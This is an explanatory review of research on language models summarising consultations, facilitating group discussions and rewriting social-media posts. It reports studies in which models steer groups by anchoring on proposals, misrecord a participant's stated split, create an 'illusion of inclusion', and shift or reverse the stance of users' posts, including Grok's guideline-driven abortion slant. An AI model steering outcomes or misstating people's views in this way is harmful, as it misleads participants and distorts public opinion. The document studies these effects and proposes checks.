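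Zhu and colleagues therefore scored minority opinions separately, using two definitions. They collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI, asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model represented the minority less well than the other respondents. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs, about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 for AI.

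For all ten questions, the researchers also used embeddings to find outliers, the comments least like the rest. These scored 0.036 lower on average, or about 0.3 points out of five, and the gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The researchers stress that this is 34 times the gap for randomly chosen comments, but the random gap should be close to zero, so the ratio would be large even if the effect were small.

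The two definitions may identify different people. Someone can hold a common view and believe it is rare, while an outlier may be a common view expressed in unusual words. In the library example, the comments about buses would probably be outliers because nobody else mentions transport, but their writers may not think of themselves as a minority. The library staff may well know they are a minority, even if their comments resemble others about cost and staffing.

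The gap appears under both definitions and in every model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. It is harder to tell whether the gap is unfair. A report meant to reflect how many people hold each view should give a small group less space, so the group's members may well feel less represented even when the report treats them correctly. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether minority views got less than their proportional share. The judge may also give unusual comments low scores because few of them appeared in its training data.

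### The order of the comments

If a model gives most weight to the start of a long document, its summary will favour people who commented early. Zhu and colleagues mention sensitivity to order as a weakness of these summaries, but they found no consistent trend when they tested for it directly. They had GPT-5 mini and a Qwen3 model summarise 500 and 1,000 comments on two topics, then checked whether a comment's position in the list predicted how well the summary represented it.

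The order of speeches did affect how accurately models summarised them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers most accurately. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured speakers at the end and completely left out many in the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5's summaries least.

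These results may differ because comments repeat one another. If a model skips the fiftieth letter about working parents, the summary still represents its writer because other letters make the same point, but if it skips a member of parliament's speech, that member's view is missing from the summary. If so, order effects in a consultation are most likely to affect people whose reason appears only once or twice, and an average over all comments would hardly show the effect.

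Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. A consultation with comments in several languages could have the same problem. Left-of-centre parties fared better than others.

### Sorting comments into themes

Reports on large consultations often group comments by theme. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four told supporters from opponents with 91% to 96% accuracy. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments. With a list of 17 themes drawn up by experts, they agreed on 29.9%.

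Some of the disagreement is superficial. One shop worker's comment got the labels "small store burden", "Inventory waste" and, from two models, "small business impact". The first and last mean nearly the same thing, but "Inventory waste" draws attention to food that will spoil. A councillor who reads only the list of themes would get a different idea of the problem depending on which model wrote it. In the library example, a model could correctly classify all twelve opponents as opposed and still label the staff's objection to Sunday shifts as "cost".

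Models may also favour some kinds of argument over others. *DOCKET* (2026) tested comments that models wrote on proposed US rules and found that 60% of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Claims from personal experience almost disappeared, at 0.8%. The researchers expect summarising tools to lean the same way, although they tested writing, not summarising. An agency would then learn only what a typical lawyer would have told it, which would be a serious loss for people whose evidence is their own experience, such as working a six-day week.

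### Writing a statement the group can accept

Unlike a report of a group's opinions, a common-ground statement needs the group's approval. The best-known system for writing one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in the *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other, so the system doesn't moderate a live discussion. They spend about 15 minutes on each question.

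1. Everybody privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The counting method stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
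5. The members rank these statements themselves, and then each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system drafts and ranks revised statements using the criticisms. The members rank the new statements and choose between the old winner and the new one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

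The mediators were not professionals, and nobody criticised or revised the statements in this comparison, so the result doesn't show that AI beats human mediators in general. The paper's opening summary reports that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher on perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges rated them clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion, but there was no significant difference in ratings for summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

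The process also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be working towards a shared text rather than anything specific to AI.

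### What happened to minority views

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence by using embeddings to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated the weight w in

statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position.

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and w was 0.29 for the first statements, matching that share. After the criticisms, w rose to 0.36, so the minority gained influence over the text, probably because its members had more to object to in the first version.

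A statement can give the minority more than its share of the text while the group still moves towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The shift isn't necessarily distortion, since some people may have heard a good reason to change their minds.

Like other stance scores, w contains little information about reasons. A statement about Sunday opening could have the right score between "for" and "against" even if it mentioned only cost and left out the objections about shifts and buses.

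### Criticisms and replies

According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the training data, the target and the vote-counting method all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

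Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2024. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. This is a reasonable defence of some statements, but the training rewarded endorsement, and people could endorse a vague text that nobody minds as well as an accurate account of a disagreement.

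A follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), concedes that with larger groups this approach might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It adds that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, and that the predicted votes may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. On hidden assumptions, it replies that a separate vote-counting step at least makes one of them visible and adjustable. For instance, an organiser could choose a rule that gives minorities extra weight and tell participants so.

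People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Unlike the DeepMind experiments, that study didn't show participants what the AI would write.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) later rebuilt the machine with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Raising the number of drafts from 1 to 50 brought no clear improvement, and a simpler method that picks the best of several drafts did better for the least satisfied member. But the paper used other models to calculate satisfaction and didn't ask any participants. DeepMind's version depended on a ranking model trained on people's choices, which did better than a larger model without that training. The rebuilt version may therefore be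 a weak test of the original. In *Habermolt* (2026), people's own AI agents write and rank the statements, which saves participants time but adds another place where a model could misstate someone's view.

### Safeguards

The best-tested way to reduce order effects is to summarise each contribution separately before combining the summaries. Cunningham and colleagues had models record the issue, position, arguments and proposals in each speech, then merge these notes by type and write the final summary. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but it also made the Claude models and GPT-5 represent the opening speakers somewhat less accurately. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the effect.

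However, the notes have to keep individual reasons. Tessler and colleagues propose in their follow-up that 1,000 residents work at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding common ground at each table, then among groups of tables, and so on. They haven't tested this. If the three residents without a Sunday bus sat at different tables, each would be outnumbered nine to one, and their reason could be dropped in the first round without anyone noticing that three people shared it.

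Shuffling the comments takes little effort, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy. It stops the same people's comments from always being in the middle, yet any single summary may still leave somebody out. It is more useful as a check. If the bus problem appears in the summary for one order and not for another, the model's choice of what to include is unstable. Comparing several models gives a similar check on themes, and Najera and colleagues recommend having a person read the comments on which models disagree. In their small trial, a person who saw the models' labels revised 21 of 40, and 9 of the revisions introduced an idea that no model had offered. The trial didn't measure whether the new labels were better.

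Tracing means numbering the comments and listing after each sentence of the summary the ones that support it. This would expose an invented opinion, or a condition like "as long as the council can afford it" that nobody proposed. Tessler and colleagues name invented opinions as a danger when a model condenses 1,000 comments, but none of these studies tested whether tracing helps readers catch them. The parliamentary study used a similar method, working back from the summary to each speaker, and three experts judged 96% of a sample of its extracts accurate. That method relied on summaries that name speakers, so anonymous comments would need numbers instead.

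Tracing finds what a summary has added, but finding omissions requires counting how many comments in each group give each reason and checking whether the summary mentions it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tests an automatic version on three debates. One of its measures is the share of arguments that favour a proposal. If the library's supporters gave two reasons and its opponents three, the share is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. If a summary keeps both supporting reasons but only the cost objection, the share rises to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, which shows that objections are missing. The measure counts arguments, not people, so the number of supporters needs a separate check. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sorted the arguments, matched human labels 68% of the time, so small differences mean little for now.

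The strongest evidence is for letting participants contest the text. Tessler and colleagues gave 50 groups two kinds of revised statement, one that used their criticisms and one written without them. The groups ranked the first kind higher, so the benefit didn't come only from spending more effort on the task. But these groups had about five members, who were paid to read and respond. A council that publishes a draft summary will hear mainly from people with time to check it. Sending each person the sentence meant to cover their comment, and asking whether it does, would make checking much quicker, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

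## Moderating a live group discussion

A council can check a summary of written comments before anybody acts on it, but in a live discussion people reply to the facilitator's message within seconds. A facilitator moderates a group without being a member of it, and is supposed to affect only how the group talks. If it affects what the group decides, it is steering the group, even if the group agrees no more than it would have without a facilitator.

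### Recap, question, invitation, proposal

Suppose three residents meet in a text chat to divide a small grant among Sunday opening, the new branch and a mobile library. One would give Sunday opening 40%, another would give it 70%, and the third has said only that the villages have no bus.

A facilitator might recap, "We have 40% and 70% for Sunday opening." This is accurate, but it omits the only reason anyone has offered, and the third resident's point has no number to compare with the other two. The facilitator's questions determine what the group talks about next, and "Which matters more, working families or staff costs?" leaves out the buses. An invitation such as "We haven't heard from you yet" can draw out a fact that nobody else knows, or push someone into taking a position too early. A proposal has the most obvious influence. If the facilitator suggests 55%, halfway between the two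 figures, anyone who objects has to explain why, although nobody had to argue for 55%.

Human moderators and members of unmoderated groups do all of this too. But one model can moderate thousands of groups, and would have the same tendencies in all of them.

### Dividing real money between charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for steering in decisions about real money. They had 879 people, in groups of three, help divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group had three rounds, with three different charities in each. In each round, members privately split a budget between the three charities, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, and then privately split it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more say over the real money, so everyone had a reason to agree.

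In the first experiment, 204 people had a different facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. All three models had the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split. In the second, 675 people had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini's job was to summarise in one of these rounds and, in the other, to watch for six problems, such as a silent member or an agreement that nobody had justified, and step in with a question or a prompt. In both rounds, it had instructions not to introduce ideas of its own.

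Only the second experiment can show what a facilitator adds, because the first had no rounds without one. These are its averages per round.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Watching for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the chat (0 to 100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after the chat | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
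| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. Agreement rose by 7.1 points both with no facilitator and with the one that watched for problems, although Parisi and colleagues call the effects "consistently positive". There was also little room for agreement to rise, because the groups started out close together and the median score after a chat with no facilitator was 100 out of 100.

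### The same agreement on a different split

Agreement hardly changed, but the groups gave less money to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations. Its share was 5.5 percentage points lower when Gemini watched for problems and 3.8 points lower when Gemini summarised. The larger shift moved only about $40 in total, by a rough calculation, because each group discussed the charity once and a round was worth about $9. The same shift in a £100,000 council budget would move £5,500.

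Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, meaning that they didn't design the experiment to test for it. They compared nine charities under two facilitators, so a gap could have arisen by chance in any of 18 comparisons. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would still be significant after correcting for that. However, three people who have just agreed on a split don't provide independent evidence, so if the test counted them separately, the p-value is too low. It is credible that the facilitators shifted some of the money, but only another experiment could show whether the same charity would lose money again.

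Parisi and colleagues' explanation, based on the transcripts, is that facilitators repeat the splits people propose, and so turn an unusual proposal into an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. In one chat, a participant wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had proposed giving the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. The third favoured animals without giving figures. Gemini restated both splits, and the first participant immediately offered to move to 50% each. Gemini then proposed that split and asked everybody to confirm it. It did ask twice whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans, and since all three participants preferred animals, the group might have chosen that split anyway.

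The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The facilitator told to summarise should have restated more proposals than the one told to watch for problems, yet it shifted the women's charity's share less. Repeating outliers would explain why shares move, but not why this one fell. The researchers didn't test a facilitator that never repeated a number.

A chat moderated by GPT-5 mini contains a simpler distortion. The model proposed three splits before anybody had given a view, then kept averaging people's replies. One participant wanted 40% for children, 40% for Sudan and 20% for the rainforest, but later listed the numbers in a different order from the one the model had asked for. Although the participant explained that humanitarian aid mattered more than the rainforest and added "20 for rainforest", GPT-5 mini recorded 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. Its final proposal gave Sudan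 45%, but counting the participant's view correctly would have made it about 52%. The chat ended four seconds later, before anyone could object.

### Feeling included

Participants significantly preferred facilitated rounds to unaided ones, and many of those who did wrote that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than in unaided rounds. The facilitator that watched for problems flagged uneven participation 277 times and invited a quiet member to speak 251 times, but this had no clear effect on how evenly members participated.

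There wasn't much inequality to correct, though. A variance of 2.2 means that members typically sent about one and a half messages more or fewer than the average of five. Message counts may also miss some influence, because a person whose point appears in a recap may have more influence without sending more messages. But the ratings for feeling heard don't support that, as they were no higher with a facilitator.

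The abstract makes stronger claims than the paper's results support. It gives inclusivity as people's main reason for preferring a facilitator, but more comments praised the summaries for adding structure (141) than for inclusivity (90), and more praised the questions for prompting thought (134) than for inclusivity (106). It also reports greater trust in the process, but the published questionnaire has no question about trust. Some people liked the unaided round best, and 239 of their comments mentioned that the group already agreed.

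In the first experiment, people liked Claude Haiku 4.5 least, although it left them the most room to talk. A company choosing a facilitator by user ratings would therefore have rejected it. Its groups sent 12.4 messages per round, compared with 10.9 for GPT-5 mini's and 10.3 for Gemini's. GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per round, while its three participants wrote about 100 in total.

The experiments also had no human facilitator for comparison, and the chats were too short for much argument. In a longer meeting, members would have more time to challenge a recap, but the facilitator would have more chances to repeat a number.

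### When each member knows something different

Everyone in a charity group read the same descriptions, so a facilitator couldn't draw out facts that only one member knew. Psychologists study that situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has different facts and the best option is clear only when the group combines them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sports event. Adding a point for each good fact about a city and subtracting one for each bad fact gives these scores:

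| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| The facts that any one member had | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Every member therefore had reason to favour Myloria at the start, although Eldoron was the best choice. The groups talked for ten minutes. Some had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, messaging them every 90 seconds. Neither kind of facilitator was given any of the facts.

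Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than unaided groups did, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of GPT-4o's groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in only 25% of theirs.

The decisions were no better. Among unaided groups, 31% chose Eldoron, compared with 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 23% of groups with GPT-4o, and chance could explain these differences. With about 70 groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The results are compatible with GPT-4o having any effect from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, relative to no help. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show what trained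 facilitators could do.

The problem was mostly how groups used the facts. If they had added up the facts they mentioned, 60% of the unaided groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Facts about Myloria, the early favourite, were more strongly linked to the final choice than facts about Eldoron. A facilitator who only makes sure everybody speaks doesn't correct that.

A newer experiment had better results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. After new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise, nudge a quiet member or argue for another candidate as devil's advocate. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. Like GPT-4o in the earlier study, it had no access to the facts. All three members chose the right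 candidate in 56.5% of groups with GPT-5, compared with 32.6% of unaided groups.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that the design of the interventions explains the difference in results, but their task was also easier. Members' facts pointed to different candidates, so one of the three began with a reason to favour the right one. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so once members had shared their facts, they only had to count those ratings. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as successful only if it was unanimous, while Alsobay and colleagues accepted a majority. Facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last dissenter in groups where two members already had the right answer.

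### Bringing in the missing side

Each group in that experiment could receive all three kinds of intervention, so the results don't show what the devil's advocate contributed. *Consensus or Diversity?*, a Dutch study by Xia, Wang and colleagues, looked more directly at whether a facilitator should seek agreement or add disagreement. Students discussed two disputed climate policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more wind farms in the North Sea. One facilitator summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The other compared the discussion with profiles based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people, chose a type of person whose view was missing and presented that person's objections, with evidence.

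Two of the four groups with the consensus-seeking facilitator moved further in the direction they already leaned, including one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Most groups with the other facilitator became more moderate. Participants found this other facilitator better at introducing missing arguments, but it didn't increase their respect or empathy for other views.

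Only 16 students took part, and there was no comparison group without AI. Two of the four groups could easily have moved by chance, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive. Still, a summary can contain only what the group has said, so it will be one-sided if the discussion was. If the three residents all wanted Sunday opening, a facilitator looking for common ground would have no reason to mention the library staff. A facilitator that brings in missing views might mention them, but somebody has to decide which absent people it should speak for, and those people can't correct it.

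Sometimes the missing view belongs to a member who is afraid to express it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people formed 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one design, the model challenged the majority every eight messages, usually with a question. In the other, the junior could also send the model a private message, which it paraphrased and posted as its own, so the seniors couldn't tell which of its posts came from the junior.

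The model's own challenges improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The private channel got juniors to contribute more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, possibly because their argument was presented as a machine's opinion and they couldn't defend it as their own. The paraphrase also turns the junior's testimony into a hypothetical objection.

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member who had a model as devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome would be the same. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides some support for the value of a lone dissenter. In that experiment, panels of AI advisers helped 348 people make individual decisions. People relied too much on the advisers when they all agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced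 the pressure to conform. The participants weren't talking to each other, so it is uncertain whether the effect would carry over to a meeting.

### When models join as members

A model can also take part in the discussion as a member. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with a 40-round game. In each round, players described the same abstract shape and then saw the description given by a new, randomly assigned partner. The researchers replaced some of the people with models and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

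When models made up one-eighth of the players, the descriptions ended up 8% more similar than in an all-human group. They were 23% less similar when models made up a third of the players, and 15% less similar when models made up half. At three-quarters, the groups agreed again, but on the kind of description the models used. People had settled on comparisons such as a sitting rabbit, while the groups dominated by models listed triangles and squares. Models influenced vocabulary at a smaller share, contributing 61% of the words in the final descriptions when they were a third of the players.

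The exact thresholds deserve little weight, because naming a shape is very different from deciding a budget and each version of the game had only 24 players, apparently in a single group. The finding most relevant to meetings is that a strong consensus can come from the members who start out most alike, and copies of one model start out very much alike.

### The case for using models at scale

Most meetings have no facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, which few committees will pay for a short discussion. Enríquez and colleagues argue that a model costs little more for each added participant, and could translate and keep order in discussions involving tens of thousands of people.

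Software can also moderate without writing anything to the group. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that has hosted more than 30,000 people in video discussions since 2018. It manages the speaking queue and the agenda, and privately encourages quiet members to talk. In a randomised Finnish trial that the paper cites, people's opinions shifted by similar amounts in person with a human moderator, on a video call with a human moderator, and on the platform without a human moderator. Software that only manages turns cannot misstate anyone's argument. But the Stanford platform also suggests arguments that the group has barely discussed. Only the person who receives a suggestion sees it, and it could influence the outcome.

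A newer Finnish experiment should help to separate these roles. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a trial with about 400 students in spring 2026 that varied whether AI helped participants learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints. The published abstract gives the design but no results.

For now, the evidence supports using a model facilitator mainly where members know different things and have a clear test of which option is best. A group that already agrees, or that shares all its information, has less to gain, and steering by the model is just as much of a concern. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that AI tools offer several options instead of one, because a single recommendation acts as an anchor. The GPT-5 mini chat suggests that a list of options can also act as an anchor, so asking members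 for their own proposals first is safer.

Showing everybody the same messages also helps. Córdova and colleagues compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that wrote to each member privately. Both led to the same number of correct decisions, but participants rated the shared facilitator higher, and some disliked that the private one told members different things. Private messages would also make it harder for a group to notice steering.

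### What to measure before adopting one

A council that wants a model to moderate residents' meetings could first run a trial in which each group discusses two comparable questions, one with the model and one without, in random order. It should record four results and not combine them into one score.

1. **The outcome.** Decide beforehand what would count as an improvement. For a question with a right answer, this could be the share of groups that find it. For a budget, it could be how many relevant facts from members' separate briefings come up in the discussion. Agreement is a useful measure only if groups start out disagreeing.
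2. **The direction of the outcome.** Compare the average share that each option gets with and without the model. If the mobile library loses 5 points whenever the model is present, that needs an explanation, even if every group was unanimous.
3. **Who speaks.** Count messages and words for each member and for the facilitator. Then read a sample of transcripts to see whether the recaps match what people said, and whose reasons the group was still discussing at the end.
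4. **Satisfaction.** Ask the same questions after both discussions, including whether people felt heard, before asking which discussion they preferred.

Measuring direction takes the most groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, the council needs about

groups = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)²,

where d is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation of the differences between each group's two discussions. A d of 0.2, which is small, requires 196 groups. With 22 groups, the council would reliably notice only a shift of about 0.6. A single town is unlikely to run enough meetings to detect subtle steering, so it should ask the supplier for results from a larger trial and read its own transcripts for misstated views and repeated numbers.

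## Editing and explaining posts across a social network

A model that moderates a meeting influences one group, and the members can read everything it writes. On a social network, the same model can rewrite posts for millions of people, and readers usually see only the result. Suppose the resident with the library letter posts about Sunday opening instead and clicks a button to improve the wording. If the new version sounds slightly firmer, hardly anyone is worse off. But if the tool shifts most people's posts on a subject in the same direction, readers may think public opinion has changed and adjust their own views.

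### Nine models and thirteen topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to improve real Twitter posts on six topics and to turn single-sentence arguments from the web into posts on eight topics. Both sets of topics included abortion. Eight of the models are open for anyone to download, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every request included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

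The researchers measured each edit's shift in stance on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When estimating the average shift, they allowed for which side the original was on, since a post that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise. In one example, a user joked ruefully that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly" and added the hashtag #feminist. The post scored 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B kept the writer's side but turned the joke into a slogan about being "unapologetically beautiful", which scored 0.97.

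The shifts were mostly in the same direction whichever company made the model. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the team's own summary, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained, and atheism and the death penalty among those that lost. With Gemma 3 12B, the average shift on improved posts was statistically significant for every topic. A few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift.

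The main estimates exclude edits that took the opposite side from the original post, but the paper's appendix counts them. The table gives the share of such edits for two of the models.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against became in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour became against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against became in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 1% |
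| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 1% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26% | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors, because the scoring method misjudged 18% of human posts on feminism. But random errors would affect both sides about equally, and the reversals don't. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma on all five topics, and on atheism its few reversals leaned slightly in the opposite direction.

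At least some of the reversals happened because the edits lost the sarcasm in the original posts. One user greeted news of cracking ice with mock alarm and the hashtag #climatechangehoax, and Ministral 3 8B rewrote the post as a sincere warning ending in #ClimateAction. Warmer wording may also play a part. It tends to sound like support for feminism, but many posts in favour of atheism mock religion, and making those warmer makes them sound respectful of faith. This would explain why the edits leaned against atheism even though the models spoke well of it when asked directly, but nobody has tested it.

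The models' stated opinions correlated moderately with how they shifted posts (r = 0.41) and accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in the shifts. Asking a chatbot for its view on gun control is therefore a poor way to predict how it will change someone's post on the subject.

### One instruction on X

X's "Explain this post" button leaves the post unchanged and adds three bullet points of context from Grok. xAI, Grok's maker, publishes the instructions for the button. To audit the button, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran these instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016, one per account. They did this five times for each post, with three claims per run, and GPT-5.4 classified the 1,170 claims as for abortion, against it or neutral.

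When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The 24-point gap in support has a 95% credible interval of 9 to 38 points, which accounts for some claims being about the same post. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts 4 points more often than pro-life ones (1 to 8).

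The researchers left out one guideline at a time and found that both gaps depended on the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in opposition by 5 (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was distinguishable from zero. The guideline limiting Grok to directly relevant context made its claims more neutral, and the one asking for scientific studies made them less neutral.

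The guideline responsible doesn't mention abortion. It may make Grok look for whatever contradicts the view it treats as mainstream, in which case the tilt could go the other way on another subject. This is a guess, because the audit covered only abortion. The audit also didn't check whether the claims were true. Three accurate facts that all support the post would still count towards the gap, and a reader who sees only those three would get a one-sided picture.

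People also consult Grok by tagging it in public replies, where its answer is often the only one available. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate. Grok's median answer took 59 seconds, while the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Few people see any one reply, but a consistent slant would reach many small audiences. It would matter most on political subjects, and *Asking Grok* classed 38% of these exchanges as political.

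### How a small shift can grow

To estimate what slanted edits might do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people blend that starting opinion with the average of what their contacts seem to think:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

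Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and λᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on their starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The new part is f, which turns a person's opinion into the one readers see after the AI edits the post. With no editing, f(x) = x.

The simplest version of f pulls every post part of the way towards a fixed point:

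f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν.

The neutral point ν is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that remains after editing. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

Suppose the town's average opinion on Sunday opening is 0.4, everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, m is 0.9 and the neutral point is 0.7. Editing everybody's posts once raises the average post by (1 − 0.9) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.03, to 0.43. People then put 30% of the weight on their starting opinions and 70% on the posts they read, so the average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.43 = 0.421. Their next posts start from this higher average, and the tool raises those too. The average opinion rises to 0.434, then 0.443, and settles at about 0.457.

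The final shift is therefore about 0.057, nearly twice the one-off shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two is

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

In the example, this is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, and all posts go through the tool.

The network doesn't always amplify the shift. If stubbornness is 0.6, the ratio falls to about 0.63 and the average moves by only 0.019. If stubbornness is almost zero, the ratio approaches 10 and the whole town drifts to 0.7, however weak the editing is. The result depends largely on stubbornness, and no one knows its value for arguments on real platforms.

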